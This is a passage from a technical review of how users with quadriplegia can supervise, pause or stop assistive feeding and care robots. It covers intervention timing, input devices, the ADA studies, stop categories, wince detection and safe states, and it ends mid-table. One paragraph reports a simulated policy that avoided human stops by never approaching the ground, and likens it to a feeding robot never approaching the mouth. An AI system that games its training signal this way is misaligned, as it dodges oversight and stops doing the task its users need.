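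A simpler correction shifts the human's input back in time. In *Improving Driver Satisfaction with a Driving Function Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, Schwager, Anastasio and colleagues (2026) extended each pedal press backwards along the route by half its length, up to three seconds, so that the new speeds also replaced those that had prompted the driver to intervene. Among 43 people in a driving simulator, the share of driving time with an intervention active fell from 55% to 23%, and mean satisfaction rose from 3.69 to 4.27 out of 5. Everyone tried the adaptive system second, so practice may explain part of the change. The system also learned from accidental inputs, and the drivers affected found the results irritating and hard to undo. A user who presses a switch during spasms could have this problem every day.

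### How good the corrections are

A correction may be poor even when the supervisor has a controller. In *Q-OIL*, Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026) asked eight people familiar with teleoperation to supervise a simulated robot arm on three tasks. The researchers recorded about 200,000 time steps and used a separately trained reference policy to estimate how good each action was. A period of stalled or reversed progress predicted a takeover better than a single poor action did. The human's action was better than the robot's in 51.8% to 69.9% of corrections. In 30.1% of takeovers, the robot ended up further from completing the task than when the human took control.

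These figures measure progress towards finishing a task, so they provide little information about safety near a person. Pulling a fork away from a user's cheek could count as lost progress. The link between stalling and takeovers is also loose. A model based on stalled progress predicted takeovers in new data better than one based on poor actions, but only 17.5% of its predicted takeovers matched real ones. A stop is therefore weak evidence about which action was wrong.

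Teegavarapu and colleagues treat corrections as hints. During reinforcement learning, their method adds a bonus for the human's corrective actions and keeps that bonus from spreading to the robot's actions just before the human took over. On two tasks with a two-armed robot, the resulting policies completed 50% and 70% of attempts, compared with 0% and 30% for the best competing method. The method still requires a person who can steer the robot, even if imperfectly.

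### A four-second drift

Suppose a feeding policy acts ten times a second. It carries the fork correctly for six seconds, and then the fork begins to drift towards the user's cheek. The table shows what EIL would record if it labelled the last 15 steps before an intervention as bad.

| Human response | Steps labelled good enough | Steps labelled bad | Recovery to copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takeover after half a second of drift | 1–50, all correct | 51–65, of which 5 are drift | From just off the path |
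| Takeover after four seconds of drift | 1–85, of which 25 are drift | 86–100, all drift | From beside the cheek |
| Bare stop after four seconds of drift | 1–85, of which 25 are drift | 86–100, all drift | None |
| No signal | All, including the whole drift | None | None |

The prompt takeover mislabels ten correct steps as bad, but other runs through the same positions will label them as good. The late takeover does more damage because two and a half seconds of drift count as approved. It also teaches the policy how to recover beside the cheek, but not how to correct the first centimetre of drift. The bare stop leaves the same labels with no recovery to copy, and HG-DAgger would get no training data from it.

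A 40-step window would cover the whole drift in this run. But if the same user signaled after only one second at the next meal, that window would mark 30 correct steps as bad. Those steps could be the final approach to the mouth, which every successful bite requires.

Results from the humanoid robot in *ROVE* also suggest that the placement of a label matters. In one comparison, when the researchers moved a training penalty from the end of the operator's adjustment period to the start of the takeover, success at erasing a whiteboard fell from 65% to 50%, a difference of only three trials in 20.

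### What a developer can do with a stop

A developer can use each stop as a negative label for the seconds before it. Spencer and colleagues prove that stop signals alone can teach a policy to stay within the good-enough region, but they assume the supervisor acts the moment the robot leaves it. A robot can also stay in that region without finishing the task. Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa (2026), in *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions*, gave simulated robots a reward of −1 for a stop and 0 otherwise. In one test, a lunar lander received a stop when it descended too fast near the ground. A method that only minimised stops learned to avoid the ground altogether. Similarly, a feeding robot could avoid every stop by never approaching the mouth.

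Pronovost and colleagues prevent this by keeping the new policy close to an earlier one that can already do part of the task. Their lander then learned to land, and the method still worked when stops came late or when some were missing or false. But it brought no meaningful improvement when the earlier policy had learned only from stops, and all their supervisors were simulated. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) likewise classes emergency stops as a supplement to other feedback, insufficient on their own for learning what people want. In *Mo' States Mo' Problems* (2019), Ainsworth, Barnes and Srinivasa used stops to speed up reinforcement learning, sometimes by a factor of ten or more, but their robots also received a separate reward for the task. A policy trained on stops reflects the user's own preferences only through the objections they managed to signal.

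Asking the user for a rating after the meal removes the time pressure. Two yes-or-no questions are enough to choose among four ratings, so even someone who answers by blinking could give one. The user can also rate runs they did not stop, so their approval of those runs no longer has to be assumed. Comparing two attempts may reveal even more. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) proves that a stop gives information only about features of the path it interrupted, whereas a comparison can also give information about features of another path. For example, a stop during an approach from the left may not reveal whether the user would prefer an approach from the right.

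Ratings take effort, depend on the user's memory, and cannot cover contact the user did not feel. They also accumulate slowly. A user who stopped the robot twice at each of three daily meals would need a year to produce as many interventions as Zhu and colleagues collected for the highway. However, the robot learns the user's own preferences, including approval as well as objection.

A helper can provide the missing recoveries by steering the robot through them. This gives the policy actions to copy, but the helper then decides what is good enough. A caregiver may prefer a faster pace or a fuller fork than the user does, and the policy will learn that preference. Helpers may also solve the same problem in different ways. Teegavarapu and colleagues found that people's corrections often followed a different strategy from the one the robot eventually settled on, such as grasping an object from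 the other side. The user can keep some say by choosing between the results of the helper's demonstrations. In simulations by Jeon and colleagues, demonstrations were the most informative feedback at first, and comparisons became more informative later.

The developer can also freeze the policy while it is in use. Stops then protect the user without changing the robot's later behaviour, and the robot learns nothing from silence or accidental presses. But it will also repeat its mistakes and won't adapt as the user's condition changes. Its policy will still reflect the preferences of whoever provided the original demonstrations, who may never have been fed by a robot. The developer can save the stops and ratings to retrain the policy later. Freezing is the safest choice until someone has measured how long the user takes to signal, because without that measurement the developer has no sound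 basis for deciding how far back a stop should count.

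## Measuring what the user can do, and how fast

How long a user takes to signal depends on the device and on what the user is doing. Someone who can stop a robot within a second between bites may be unable to signal while chewing. An assessor therefore has to time each device during the task and work out how far the robot could move before it responds to the signal.

### A time budget for intervention

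While a person reacts to a robot's mistake, the robot keeps moving. The distance it covers is

*d* = *v*(t_notice + t_signal + t_robot) + braking distance,

where *v* is the robot's speed. The notice time runs from the start of the mistake until the user realises that something is wrong. The signal time runs from then until the input device registers the user's response. The robot time covers the rest, until the robot begins to brake.

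The ADA feeding robot initially approached its users' mouths at 0.1 metres per second (Nanavati, Gordon and colleagues, 2025, *Lessons Learned from Designing and Evaluating a Robot-assisted Feeding System*). As an illustration, if the three times add up to 1.5 seconds and the braking distance is negligible, the fork travels 15 cm before it stops. If they add up to 5 seconds, it travels 50 cm.

The same formula gives a speed limit. If the fork may travel no more than 5 cm after a mistake and the user needs 5 seconds to stop it, it can move at only 1 cm per second. The last 30 cm to the mouth would then take 30 seconds instead of three. Users would mind the wait, since four of the five participants in the first ADA study ranked speed as the aspect of feeding robots that most needed work. Slowing the robot only near the face limits the delay, and a faster input device reduces it further.

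### Input channels and when they fail

The table lists results from the ADA study and two home trials of wearable controls. The times measure different things, so they cannot be used to rank the devices.

| Channel | What researchers measured | When it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Touch or stylus | About 6 seconds to choose a bite on a screen | A pop-up covers the controls, or part of the screen is out of reach |
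| Mouth joystick | 10 seconds to choose a bite | The user is chewing or talking, or the fork is in the way |
| Voice | 22 seconds to choose a bite | The user is chewing, or anyone is talking |
| Head motion | 20 sensor readings a second; no reaction time | The user has a spasm or looks around, or the sensor drifts |
| Muscle signals | 0.24–0.44 seconds to recognise a gesture | The sensors shift on the skin |

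Choosing a bite means picking a point on a camera image, which is awkward by voice because the user has to zoom in through a grid. A single stop command should be quicker with any of these devices. Periods when a device does not work at all are a more serious problem. The ADA user who relied on voice control chewed for about 30 seconds per bite and could not give voice commands during that time. To travel no more than 5 cm during a 30-second delay, the robot would have to move at less than 2 mm per second, so voice control could not protect him while he chewed. During that time, he could stop the robot only with a separate emergency-stop button, which the researchers had mounted within his reach.

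Jonathan Ko, a co-author of the ADA study who has a C2 injury, used a mouth joystick. He clicks by sucking air through a straw, so clicking while chewing could make him choke. He could use the joystick while other people talked, but after a bite he had to move his head around the fork to reach it. Participants who used touch or a stylus could send the robot away while still chewing.

Users can control a robot with head motion, which leaves the mouth free. In *Independence in the Home*, Padmanabha, Gupta and colleagues (2024) tested a head-worn sensor for seven days with Henry Evans, who has quadriplegia and cannot speak. A Stretch robot moved when he moved his head more than 10 degrees from its starting position, and stopped when he returned it to the centre. He could tilt his head only 17 degrees sideways, so he steered by nodding and turning. He changed modes by clicking a computer mouse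 with his thumb.

This gave him continuous control without a screen in front of his face, but the sensor could not distinguish commands from other head movements, so the robot also moved when he had a spasm or looked around the room. When his legs shook in the wheelchair, the readings drifted, and he could not tell until the robot moved. The robot's base could reach 0.3 metres per second, so if a response took 1.5 seconds, for example, the robot could travel 45 cm in that time.

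Evans also improved his own means of intervening. At first he had to click several times to put the robot into idle mode, in which it ignores his head movements. His hand often clenches during a spasm, when he coughs, or when the robot does something unexpected, so he suggested holding the button down instead. The change let these clenches, which he could not always control, stop the robot.

Muscle signals leave both the head and the mouth free. The sleeves that Yang and colleagues tested at home have 128 electrodes on each forearm and can detect attempted movements in paralysed muscles. The software issues a command only when at least 6 of 11 successive readings agree, which takes 0.24 to 0.44 seconds. A robot moving at 0.1 metres per second covers 2.4 to 4.4 cm in that time, or about half to nearly nine-tenths of a 5 cm allowance, before adding the user's reaction time. But this filtering,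 together with a smoothing step, cut the rate of false commands from 4.2% to 0.1% on the left arm and from 8.3% to 0.5% on the right.

The user's condition also matters. On one day of the trial, the man appeared to miss several cues after a night without sleep. A steering error also brought the robot's arm and wrist into contact with his torso, but did not injure him. A researcher stayed nearby throughout to stop the robot if necessary.

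An assessor should also check what the robot does when the input ends. Ranganeni, Ponto and Cakmak (2023), in *Evaluating Customization of Remote Tele-operation Interfaces for Assistive Robots*, offered three kinds of button. The first moved the robot for two seconds per press, the second moved it for as long as the user held the button, and the third moved it until the user clicked again. If the user suddenly cannot signal, the robot stops within two seconds with the first button but keeps moving with the third. Yet none of the ten participants with motor impairments preferred the two-second button, because repeated clicking tired them. One man used a head array, a set of switches around the headrest, which did not let him press and hold.

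### Timing a particular user

The assessment can start with an inventory of the user's equipment. Before each ADA meal, the researchers asked participants which devices they used, where those were mounted, and what else was attached near their head or chair. A deployer also needs to know which devices still work when the user is in bed, since a joystick fixed to a wheelchair may not.

Two kinds of trial then separate the parts of the budget. In the first, the assessor gives an obvious cue, such as a light, and the user signals as soon as they see it. This mostly measures the signal time and the robot time. In the second, the robot makes an unannounced mistake, with the arm too far away to touch anyone, and the assessor measures the time from the mistake until the robot stops. The difference between the two results is roughly the extra time the user needs to notice and judge a real mistake.

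The assessor should repeat both trials under task conditions: with food in the user's mouth, with the arm between the user and the screen, during conversation, and late in the day when the user is tired. The slowest results matter more than the average. If a user stops a robot moving at 10 cm/s in 1.5 seconds nine times and in 5 seconds once, a limit based on the median would allow for 15 cm of travel when the robot could cover 50 cm. If the user never manages to signal during a trial, there is no response time to average, so the assessor should report that trial separately rather than drop it.

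Even careful trials may overestimate what the user can do, because a drill is less frightening than a real mistake. Twice in the first three days of his trial, Evans became nervous and froze as the robot came close to hitting him, and a researcher pressed the emergency stop. He froze even though he had years of experience with assistive robots and a working control under his thumb.

### The case that users can already take over

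Despite these limits, many people with quadriplegia control robots well once they have a suitable interface, so one could object that the user can intervene after all. Perhaps developers should give users better controls instead of looking for someone else to supervise.

All ten participants with motor impairments in the study by Ranganeni and colleagues completed every task, including picking up rubbish and dropping it in a recycling bin. They controlled the robot over the internet with devices ranging from a trackpad to a stylus held in the mouth. Evans completed all 17 of his planned task attempts, 13 of them without a researcher having to reset the robot or its surroundings. His time on the daily task of moving a blanket, wiping his face with a tissue and throwing the tissue away fell by 47% over the week.

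Some users would also rather steer than let a policy do the work. Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *SAPS*, combined a learned policy's actions with a person's joystick commands:

action = α × policy's action + (1 − α) × human's action.

When the person gives no input, α is 1 and the policy has full control. The researchers tested three rules for what happens when the person does give input. Under "takeover", α falls to 0. Under "blending", it is always 0.5. Under the "cosine" rule, it depends on the angle θ between the two commands:

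α = 1 / (1 + e^(−6 cos θ)).

Thirteen able-bodied people used a real robot arm for tasks such as stacking cups. The success rate was 77.4% with takeover, 34.5% when they steered alone, and 8.3% when the policy acted alone.

The researchers then tested the system at home with a 40-year-old man who has a complete C5 injury. He operated large joysticks and buttons with his remaining shoulder movement. In simulation, sharing control with the policy raised his success rate by 8.3% and cut his task times by 16.9%. On the real arm, it cut his times by 15.5% and left his success rate unchanged. He still ranked steering alone first in both settings. On the real arm, he rated the workload of steering alone at 27.5 out of 100, compared with 36.7 for takeover, 40.0 for the cosine rule and 44.2 for blending.

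Zhou and colleagues suggest that the user's unusual expertise may explain his preference for direct control. He also had no training with the shared system and did not know which rule was active. One expert's ratings cannot show what most users want, but they are a good reason to offer direct control instead of assuming that more autonomy means less work.

The rule for sharing control would matter a lot near a user's face. If a policy pushes a fork towards a cheek and the user pulls back equally hard, blending leaves the fork where it is. The cosine rule gives the user 99.8% of the control then, but only half if they push sideways, so the fork would keep approaching at half speed. Takeover gives the user full control but returns it to the policy as soon as they let go of the joystick, so a user whose hand slips could restart the movement they were trying to prevent. None of the study's tasks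 brought a tool to a person's body, so they did not test this.

### The ADA feeding studies

The ADA studies come closer to the situation that matters, because the robot brings a fork to the face of someone who cannot push it away. The researchers designed the system with Ko and Tyler Schrenk. Schrenk, who also had quadriplegia and died before the home study, observed that users could resolve many off-nominal events themselves if they had enough control. The robot is a JACO arm with a camera on its wrist and a fork in its gripper, and the user controls it through a web app on their own phone, tablet or laptop.

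To take a bite, the user selects a point on a live picture of the plate. A learned model outlines three possible pieces of food around that point, and the user picks one. The robot skewers it and waits. When the user is ready, the robot moves to where the camera can see their face, finds the mouth and brings the fork to it in a straight line. The user then tells the robot to move away. Users can have the robot continue automatically at some of these steps.

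The app offers three levels of control. At the highest, the user supervises the robot as it moves and can pause it. Pausing opens the second level, which has options such as resuming, going back or trying again. At the lowest level, teleoperation, the user moves the fork or individual joints directly.

In the first study, five participants and Ko each ate a meal of their choice in a cafeteria, office or conference room. They could pause the robot and choose what it did next, but they could not teleoperate it. One researcher ate with them, another took notes, and a third watched the software, ready to shut it down. The median time per bite ranged from 1 minute to almost 2½ minutes. The table shows who dealt with the off-nominal events.

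| User | Input device | Resolved by the user | Researcher acted by hand | Researcher acted in software |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C3 injury | Voice | 8 | 1 | 0 |
| C5 injury | Stylus | 2 | 5 | 5 |
| Arthrogryposis (stiff joints from birth) | Stylus | 7 | 6 | 1 |
| C3 injury | Touch | 22 | 2 | 1 |
| C5–6 injury | Touch | 5 | 0 | 1 |
| C2 injury (Ko) | Mouth joystick | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| **Total** | | **47** | **15** | **9** |

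Users therefore resolved 47 events, or about two-thirds, and researchers intervened 24 times. The paper's text gives the share of events each participant could resolve as 16% for the first and 88% for the second, but these figures appear to be swapped. The first participant, the voice user, resolved 8 of 9 events, and the second, the woman with the C5 injury, resolved 2 of 12. She had more use of her arms than he did, but her meal had more faults that the app could not fix, such as a crooked fork and a sensor that kept disconnecting.

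In the second study, Ko used the robot at home for five days and fed himself ten meals, some in bed and some in his wheelchair. This time he could teleoperate the arm and change the positions it moved through. The robot worked well on its own at some meals and poorly at others. It picked up at least 80% of bites on its own at five of the ten meals, and brought at least 80% to his mouth without teleoperation at six.

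Poor lighting sometimes made the robot so unreliable at finding Ko's face that he did not want it to approach by itself. He steered it to his mouth instead, but this took many separate movements and could be tiring. He then changed the arm's resting position so that turning a single joint would carry the fork straight to his mouth, which reduced teleoperation to one button. He had done the difficult steering in advance, when nothing was urgent, so during the meal he only had to control the movement along a path he had already chosen.

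An occupational therapist judged that the robot raised Ko's independence at meals from "dependent" to "supervision", meaning that a caregiver stays on standby. Ko could watch television while eating, but he could not work because he had to monitor the robot. A deployer who relies on the user to notice mistakes has to account for the attention this takes.

### Which problems users could fix

According to the first study's event log, 27 of the 47 successes involved a problem on the screen or in the choice of food, such as a pop-up hiding the app or the model outlining the wrong piece. In another 18, the robot had stopped, stalled or failed to start, and the user told it to try again or go back. These users could take as long as they needed. One participant talked for about two minutes with the fork in front of his face before sending it away, and another forgot for about a minute that she had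 to press a button. Neither delay did any harm, because the arm was not moving.

Only the remaining two events involved an arm moving somewhere the user did not want. In one, a participant accidentally started moving an empty fork to his mouth and promptly paused it. In the other, the voice user pressed "back" by mistake. The arm retreated, but a software fault then sent it straight back to his face, and he sent it away only after it had arrived. The arm stopped where it should because it was repeating a normal approach, but the same response would have been too late if the arm had been heading for his eye.

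Two of the researchers' interventions involved fast events. In each, the arm made a very large, unnecessary swing near the plate. Ko stopped one himself by pressing the emergency stop, but it counts as a researcher intervention because the researchers had to restart the software. In the other, a researcher pressed the stop button but the press did not register, so a colleague shut down the control software. Ko's quick response supports the objection, since he has one of the highest injuries in the study. But two swings are too few to show how often users would catch one.

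Most of what the researchers did by hand could not have been done through any interface. They straightened the fork in the gripper eight times, moved the plate three times and raised the bag containing the wireless router twice. They also lifted the arm once, after the fork became stuck against the plate and the force on it blocked all further movement. A user with teleoperation might have freed the fork but would still have needed someone else to straighten it, though the researchers later fixed the loose gripper finger that had caused the misalignment.

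The studies provide little evidence about mistakes near the mouth because the robot made so few. It stopped where the voice user could eat the food in 94% of attempts, and did so in every attempt for the other users. Also, a conventional program planned the approach to the mouth, and the controller aborted it at light contact, so a learned policy that controls the whole movement could fail in ways these users never encountered.

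The objection therefore holds for a large class of problems. If the robot halts safely by itself, a user with a suitable interface can often decide what to do next better than anyone else. The objection is much weaker when the robot keeps moving, because the user then has only the time in the budget. The voice user resolved a larger share of his problems than anyone else, but during the 30 seconds he spent chewing each bite, he could not have stopped the robot with the app and would have had to rely on the emergency-stop button.

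## Giving the user a way to stop or pause the robot

The button the voice user could press while he chewed was a standard accessibility switch, a large button made for people with limited movement. Besides finding a switch the user can press, the designer has to decide what the robot does when the stop signal arrives, what it does if the signal can't get through, and how the user restarts the robot.

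### Emergency stops, run-stops and pauses

ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2015), the international standard numbered ISO 13850, defines an emergency stop as a function that a single human action sets off to avert or reduce a hazard. People often use the term more loosely for any red button on a robot. Under the standard, an emergency stop must work at all times and override whatever else the machine is doing, without impairing protective functions such as the release of a trapped person. The machine must then stay stopped until someone deliberately resets it, and the reset must not start it moving.

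ISO also requires that anyone be able to press the button without first thinking about the consequences. The designer therefore has to make the halt safe at every point in the task, including when a fork is between the user's teeth. An emergency stop may only supplement other safeguards, so the robot's speed and force must still be limited, however good the button is.

A run-stop halts the robot but need not meet this standard. One example is the button on the head of a Stretch robot. According to Hello Robot's *Stretch 4 Safety Guide*, it is not equivalent to an industrial emergency stop and has no safety guarantees. Tapping the button disables the main joints, and holding it for more than two seconds enables them again. Hello Robot wants an experienced operator to keep the button within reach, which a user with quadriplegia usually cannot do. In the home trial by Yang and colleagues, the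 button was for the researcher or a caregiver to use.

A pause keeps the power and position control on, so the task can resume. On Opentrons laboratory robots, a software pause lets the operator resume or cancel the job, while the emergency stop always cancels it. A user who can pause with little disruption can do so for a cough or a question from across the table, without first deciding whether the situation is serious.

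Engineers also classify stops by what happens to the power, using categories from IEC 60204-1, the standard for electrical equipment on machines. The table is based on descriptions from Universal Robots, a maker of industrial arms, and its *Glossary*.

| Category | How the arm halts | Power afterwards | Use on this maker's arms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Each joint brakes as fast as it can, so the arm may leave its path | Off immediately | Faults and exceeded safety limits |
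| 1 | The arm brakes under control and stays on its path | Off once the arm is still | Emergency stop |
| 2 | The arm brakes under control | On, holding position | Protective stop |

When a fork is a centimetre from someone's lips, it matters if the arm leaves its path as it stops. A category 2 stop is the closest match to a pause. In the version made by the manufacturer Rainbow Robotics, a category 0 stop cuts the power if the arm moves while it is supposed to be holding still.

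ADA's button connects to a laptop through an audio cable, and a program on the laptop has to detect the press, so the button's reliability depends on the laptop's. Nanavati and colleagues call the button an emergency stop, but in the terms used here it is a run-stop.

### Choosing a signal that the task leaves free

Designers of assistive workstations were working on this problem in the 1980s. Grice and colleagues review several of their machines, including the Desktop Vocational Assistant Robot (DeVAR), which mostly took spoken commands, including "stop". DeVAR also halted at loud noises, so a user who could not say the word could shout instead. For a user who could not shout, it had a panic switch near the cheek that they could reach by turning their head. It also stopped when it met an obstruction of more than about 2 kg.

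On a later workstation called MASTER, an occupational therapist placed the stop button within reach of a body part the user could still move, such as a foot, chin, elbow or shoulder. Pressing it started a chain of safety routines written for that robot, so the designers had planned what would happen after the stop.

A third workstation used one chin switch both to give commands and to stop the robot. While the robot was moving, a single press halted it. The user is already in position to press the switch, but if it breaks, the user loses both the controls and the stop. Grice and colleagues argue for a separate stop device, because nobody can foresee every emergency that a general-purpose robot might cause.

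These workstations also relied on distance. DeVAR could bring a spoon or an electric razor to the user's face only at the limit of its reach. Grice and colleagues point out that this works much like the fence around a factory robot, but that it prevents most care on the body and doesn't work for a mobile robot, whose reach moves with it. A robot that shaves or feeds people therefore depends more on the stop signal than DeVAR did.

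The table lists possible signals and what could block or falsely trigger them. Most entries are inferences from how each signal works, so an assessor should check them with the user.

| Signal | What the user needs | Likely problems |
|---|---|---|
| Cheek or head switch | Some head movement | The arm is beside the head, or the robot is shaving that cheek |
| Chin switch | Jaw or neck movement | Chewing presses it |
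| Foot, elbow or shoulder switch | Some movement below the neck | Spasms press it, or it stays on the wheelchair when the user goes to bed |
| Spoken word | Clear speech | Food or a toothbrush is in the mouth |
| Loud noise | Any sound loud enough | The mouth is full, or someone drops a pan |
| Wince | Control of the muscles around the eyes | The user smiles, or the robot wipes near the eye |

To choose among them, the assessor can go through the task stage by stage and note what the user's mouth, head, eyes and hands are doing. During a bite, the mouth is occupied and the head has to stay close to the position the robot detected, which favours a foot switch or a cheek switch that needs only a slight turn. According to its maker, quoted in The Robot Report, the Obi feeding robot works with off-the-shelf switches for anyone who can move a muscle or make a sound. These include sip-and-puff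 straws, which work for giving commands but are little use for stopping the robot while a spoon is in the user's mouth.

The signal also has to suit the person. Henry Evans's head-worn interface originally used voice commands for changing modes and pausing, but thumb clicks replaced them (Robotics & Automation News, 2024).

### The wouse, a wince detector

Grice and colleagues proposed wincing as a stop signal because it needs neither the mouth nor the hands. People wince naturally when something hurts, and many people with quadriplegia can still wince on purpose. In 2012, the team presented the wouse (short for "wince mouse"), which Evans helped design. It lets the user stop a PR2, a large two-armed research robot, by wincing.

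An optical mouse measures how the surface beneath it moves. The researchers took the sensor from a wireless mouse and fixed it inside the left arm of a pair of safety glasses, just behind the eye, where a wince pulls the skin forward. The sensor reports each movement as two components, *x* and *y*. The software treats a movement as noise and discards it if

√(*x*² + *y*²) < 2.5.

The paper's printed pseudocode has this test the wrong way round, which would matter to anyone rebuilding the device.

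The software adds each movement that passes to a window covering the last 250 milliseconds. With a longer window, it recognised winces slightly better but stopped the robot later. It describes the movement with five numbers: the movement's size and direction, and the count, total size and average direction of all movements in the window. A support vector machine, a program that learns a boundary between two groups of examples, uses these numbers to classify the movement as a wince or not. If it detects a wince, the robot halts its motors and goes into standby, as it would if someone pressed its run-stop.

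In the first experiment, ten able-bodied people followed prompts to wince, nod, shake their heads or show one of six emotions, performing each of the nine actions 30 times. Only three of them moved the sensor enough for the researchers to train and test a classifier. Two others produced no readings.

| Person | Winces detected | Other actions mistaken for winces |
|---|---|---|
| Subject 1 | 21 of 30 (70%) | 7.7% |
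| Subject 9 | 29 of 30 (97%) | 12.3% |
| Subject 10 | 30 of 30 (100%) | 5.0% |
| All three, with pooled data | 73 of 90 (81%) | 9.1% |

Classifiers trained on one person's data caught 80 of the 90 winces, seven more than those trained on pooled data, so training the device for each user is worthwhile. Poor fit is the larger problem. If the wouse had missed every wince by the other seven people, it would have caught only 24% across all ten. Expressions of disgust and joy caused the most false alarms, probably because both raise the cheeks, so a user might accidentally stop the robot by laughing.

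The second experiment imitated a robot cleaning someone's face. Four able-bodied people stuck nine pieces of masking tape to the left side of their faces and scraped them off against a tool that the PR2 held still. The scraping caused no false alarms, although people contorted their faces and knocked the glasses. Each person then winced once on request, and the wouse detected two of the four winces. It misclassified one, and the other produced no movement above the noise threshold. That threshold probably also helps explain the lack of false alarms, because scraping rarely produced a movement large enough to reach the classifier.

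Grice and colleagues also built an improved version, with levers that hold the sensor about a millimetre from the skin, but reported no detection results for it. The wouse is a good idea, but the evidence for it is weak because nobody in either experiment had a motor impairment and everyone winced on request rather than in pain.

### Why most alarms would be false

Even with the pooled result of 81% detection and 9% false alarms, the wouse would be a poor emergency stop, because emergencies are rare. Suppose one facial expression in 1,000 is a wince in an emergency. Of 100,000 expressions, 100 would be emergency winces, and the wouse would catch 81 and miss 19. The other 99,900 expressions would set off about 9,130 false alarms. Only 81 of roughly 9,210 alarms, or 0.9%, would be real.

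For half the alarms to be real at the same detection rate, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 9.1% to about 0.08%. The actual rate at a meal might be well below 9.1%, since the people in the first experiment were acting out strong emotions and the face-scraping task caused no false alarms. But making the classifier more sensitive, to catch the 19% it misses, would raise the false-alarm rate.

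False alarms matter less if the response to them is mild. If every alarm cut the robot's power, the user would lose time and the robot might spill a drink it was carrying. Grice and colleagues suggest a "soft-stop", a protective response that leaves the power on. A soft-stop might also encourage the user to signal earlier, while the trouble is still developing.

A wince could therefore trigger a pause, while a cheek switch triggers the full stop. A second signal also reduces missed emergencies. If the switch failed in one emergency out of ten, independently of the wouse, both would fail in about 2% of emergencies. The real figure would probably be higher, because a spasm or a badly placed robot arm could block both signals at once.

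### Voice and wearable stops tested since

*VoiceGuard* (Xiao and Cossovich, 2026) is the most direct recent test. The researchers mounted a low-cost arm on a wheelchair and trained a policy for each delivery task on 50 demonstrations. The user's spoken requests go over the internet to a language model, but a detector on a laptop listens continuously for "stop" and "pause" and signals the arm's controller directly. The user can therefore still stop the arm if the network or the language model fails.

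The arm halted all 20 times someone said "stop" as it approached its target. The median delay from the end of the word until the last joint stopped moving was 210 milliseconds. A fork moving at 10 cm per second would travel about 2 cm in that time, in addition to the distance it covered while the user noticed the problem and spoke.

Twenty successes in a row are encouraging, but they are compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 14% (at 95% confidence). The participants were members of the laboratory, and a study with wheelchair users was still under ethics review. Xiao and Cossovich did not report how often the detector stopped the arm by mistake, for example because someone on television said "stop". If a caregiver says it, the robot should probably obey.

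Chewing and talking can themselves serve as signals. *WAFFLE* (2025) detects them with a throat microphone and a glasses-mounted motion sensor, and a learned model converts the readings into commands to proceed or stop. The user chooses how assertive the robot should be. The paper reports tests with 15 people without motor impairments and then with two people who had them.

*An Adaptable, Safe, and Portable Robot-Assisted Feeding System* (Gordon, Jenamani et al., 2024) describes a robot that uses cameras for a similar purpose. It pauses on its way to the mouth if the user is talking or has their mouth closed. Both methods could keep a fork from approaching while someone like the ADA voice user was chewing, but neither would let a user report an unexpected emergency.

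### When silence means stop

All these signals require something from the user or the equipment when something is already going wrong. Another approach is to let the robot move only while it receives a continuous signal. If the user faints, a cable breaks or a battery runs out, the signal ends and the robot halts. The designer has defined silence as a command to stop, so the robot does not have to infer whether silence means approval.

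Engineers call a control hold-to-run when the user provides the continuous signal. For example, users of the standard JACO joystick hold down the Home button until the arm reaches its preset position, according to Kinova's *User Guide*. Factories use enabling switches in a related way. DGUV's *Industrial robots*, guidance from Germany's statutory accident insurers, describes a mode in which trained staff can select high speed with an extra press but lose that option if they don't use the enabling switch for a certain time.

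Holding a switch is tiring. One participant in the first ADA study ate 30 bites at a median of 70 seconds each, so holding a switch throughout would have taken about 35 minutes. If the user had to hold it only while the robot moved the last 30 cm to the mouth, at 10 cm per second, the total would fall to a minute and a half, and the user's hand or head would be free for most of the meal.

Spasms are harder to design around. A hold-to-run control stops the robot unnecessarily if a spasm opens the user's hand, and keeps it moving if a spasm closes the hand, because the user cannot let go. Many industrial enabling switches have three positions to deal with this, so the robot halts if the operator releases the switch or squeezes it hard. For a single user, the designer can often find out which movement the spasms cause and make that movement stop the robot, as Evans did with his clenching hand.

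A heartbeat applies the same principle to the equipment. One program regularly sends a message that all is well, and the robot stops if the messages stop arriving. In ADA, a watchdog program checks 60 times a second that the force sensor and the stop button are connected and that nobody has pressed the button. Motion stops if no all-clear arrives for half a second, or about 30 messages in a row. According to Nanavati and colleagues, putting these checks in one program makes the safety-critical code easier to verify.

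A fork moving at 10 cm per second covers 5 cm in half a second, which would use up the whole allowance in the earlier time-budget example. A shorter timeout would reduce this distance, but a brief software delay could then interrupt the meal. The robot may stop sooner when someone presses the button, since Gordon and colleagues describe that stop as immediate. A deployer should measure both cases.

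A heartbeat shows that the equipment is running, but not that the user can signal. ADA's watchdog would keep sending all-clears if the button slipped out of the user's reach. The wouse also has a heartbeat, and the PR2 beeps and issues warnings if it stops. But the heartbeat would continue even if the sensor could not detect the user's winces, as happened with several people in the experiments. The watchdog can also fail along with the system it monitors. If ADA's whole laptop froze, the program waiting for the all-clear might freeze too, and the outcome would depend on what the arm does when it stops receiving commands.

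### Choosing a safe state

A safe state is the condition a robot enters after a stop, chosen so that staying in it does no harm. The main options are to hold still under power, move away, go limp or cut the power. Cutting the power affects different arms very differently.

When a robot arm loses power, it may fall, lock in place, or lock only some of its joints. Kinova's JACO arm falls, and Kinova tells users to support its wrist before switching it off. *Somatic Safety* (2025) describes a workshop where an arm locked. A dancer had removed their prostheses and was resting on cushions when the arm turned towards their legs. About two seconds later, with the arm close to the dancer's thigh, a person assigned to the stop button pressed it. The power went off and the arm froze with a loud clunk. On the Meca500, a small industrial arm, cutting the mains power locks the first three joints but frees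 the wrist, so the tool may sink and injure someone, according to the *User Manual*.

If a robot arm goes limp when stopped, people can push it away. Hello Robot's *Safely backdriving the robot* recommends pressing the run-stop before moving a Stretch's joints by hand, although forcing the wrist or gripper while it is holding a position can damage it. Being able to push the arm helps a caregiver more than a user who cannot lift their own arms. Joints that resist being moved may still not support the robot's weight. After an emergency stop, the robot in Rainbow Robotics' *Emergency Stop and Recovery Procedures* stiffens its legs against outside movement but may still settle to the ground.

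The table compares the four options for three objects. These are engineering judgements, not test results.

| Response | Fork in the mouth | Razor on the cheek | Held cup |
|---|---|---|---|
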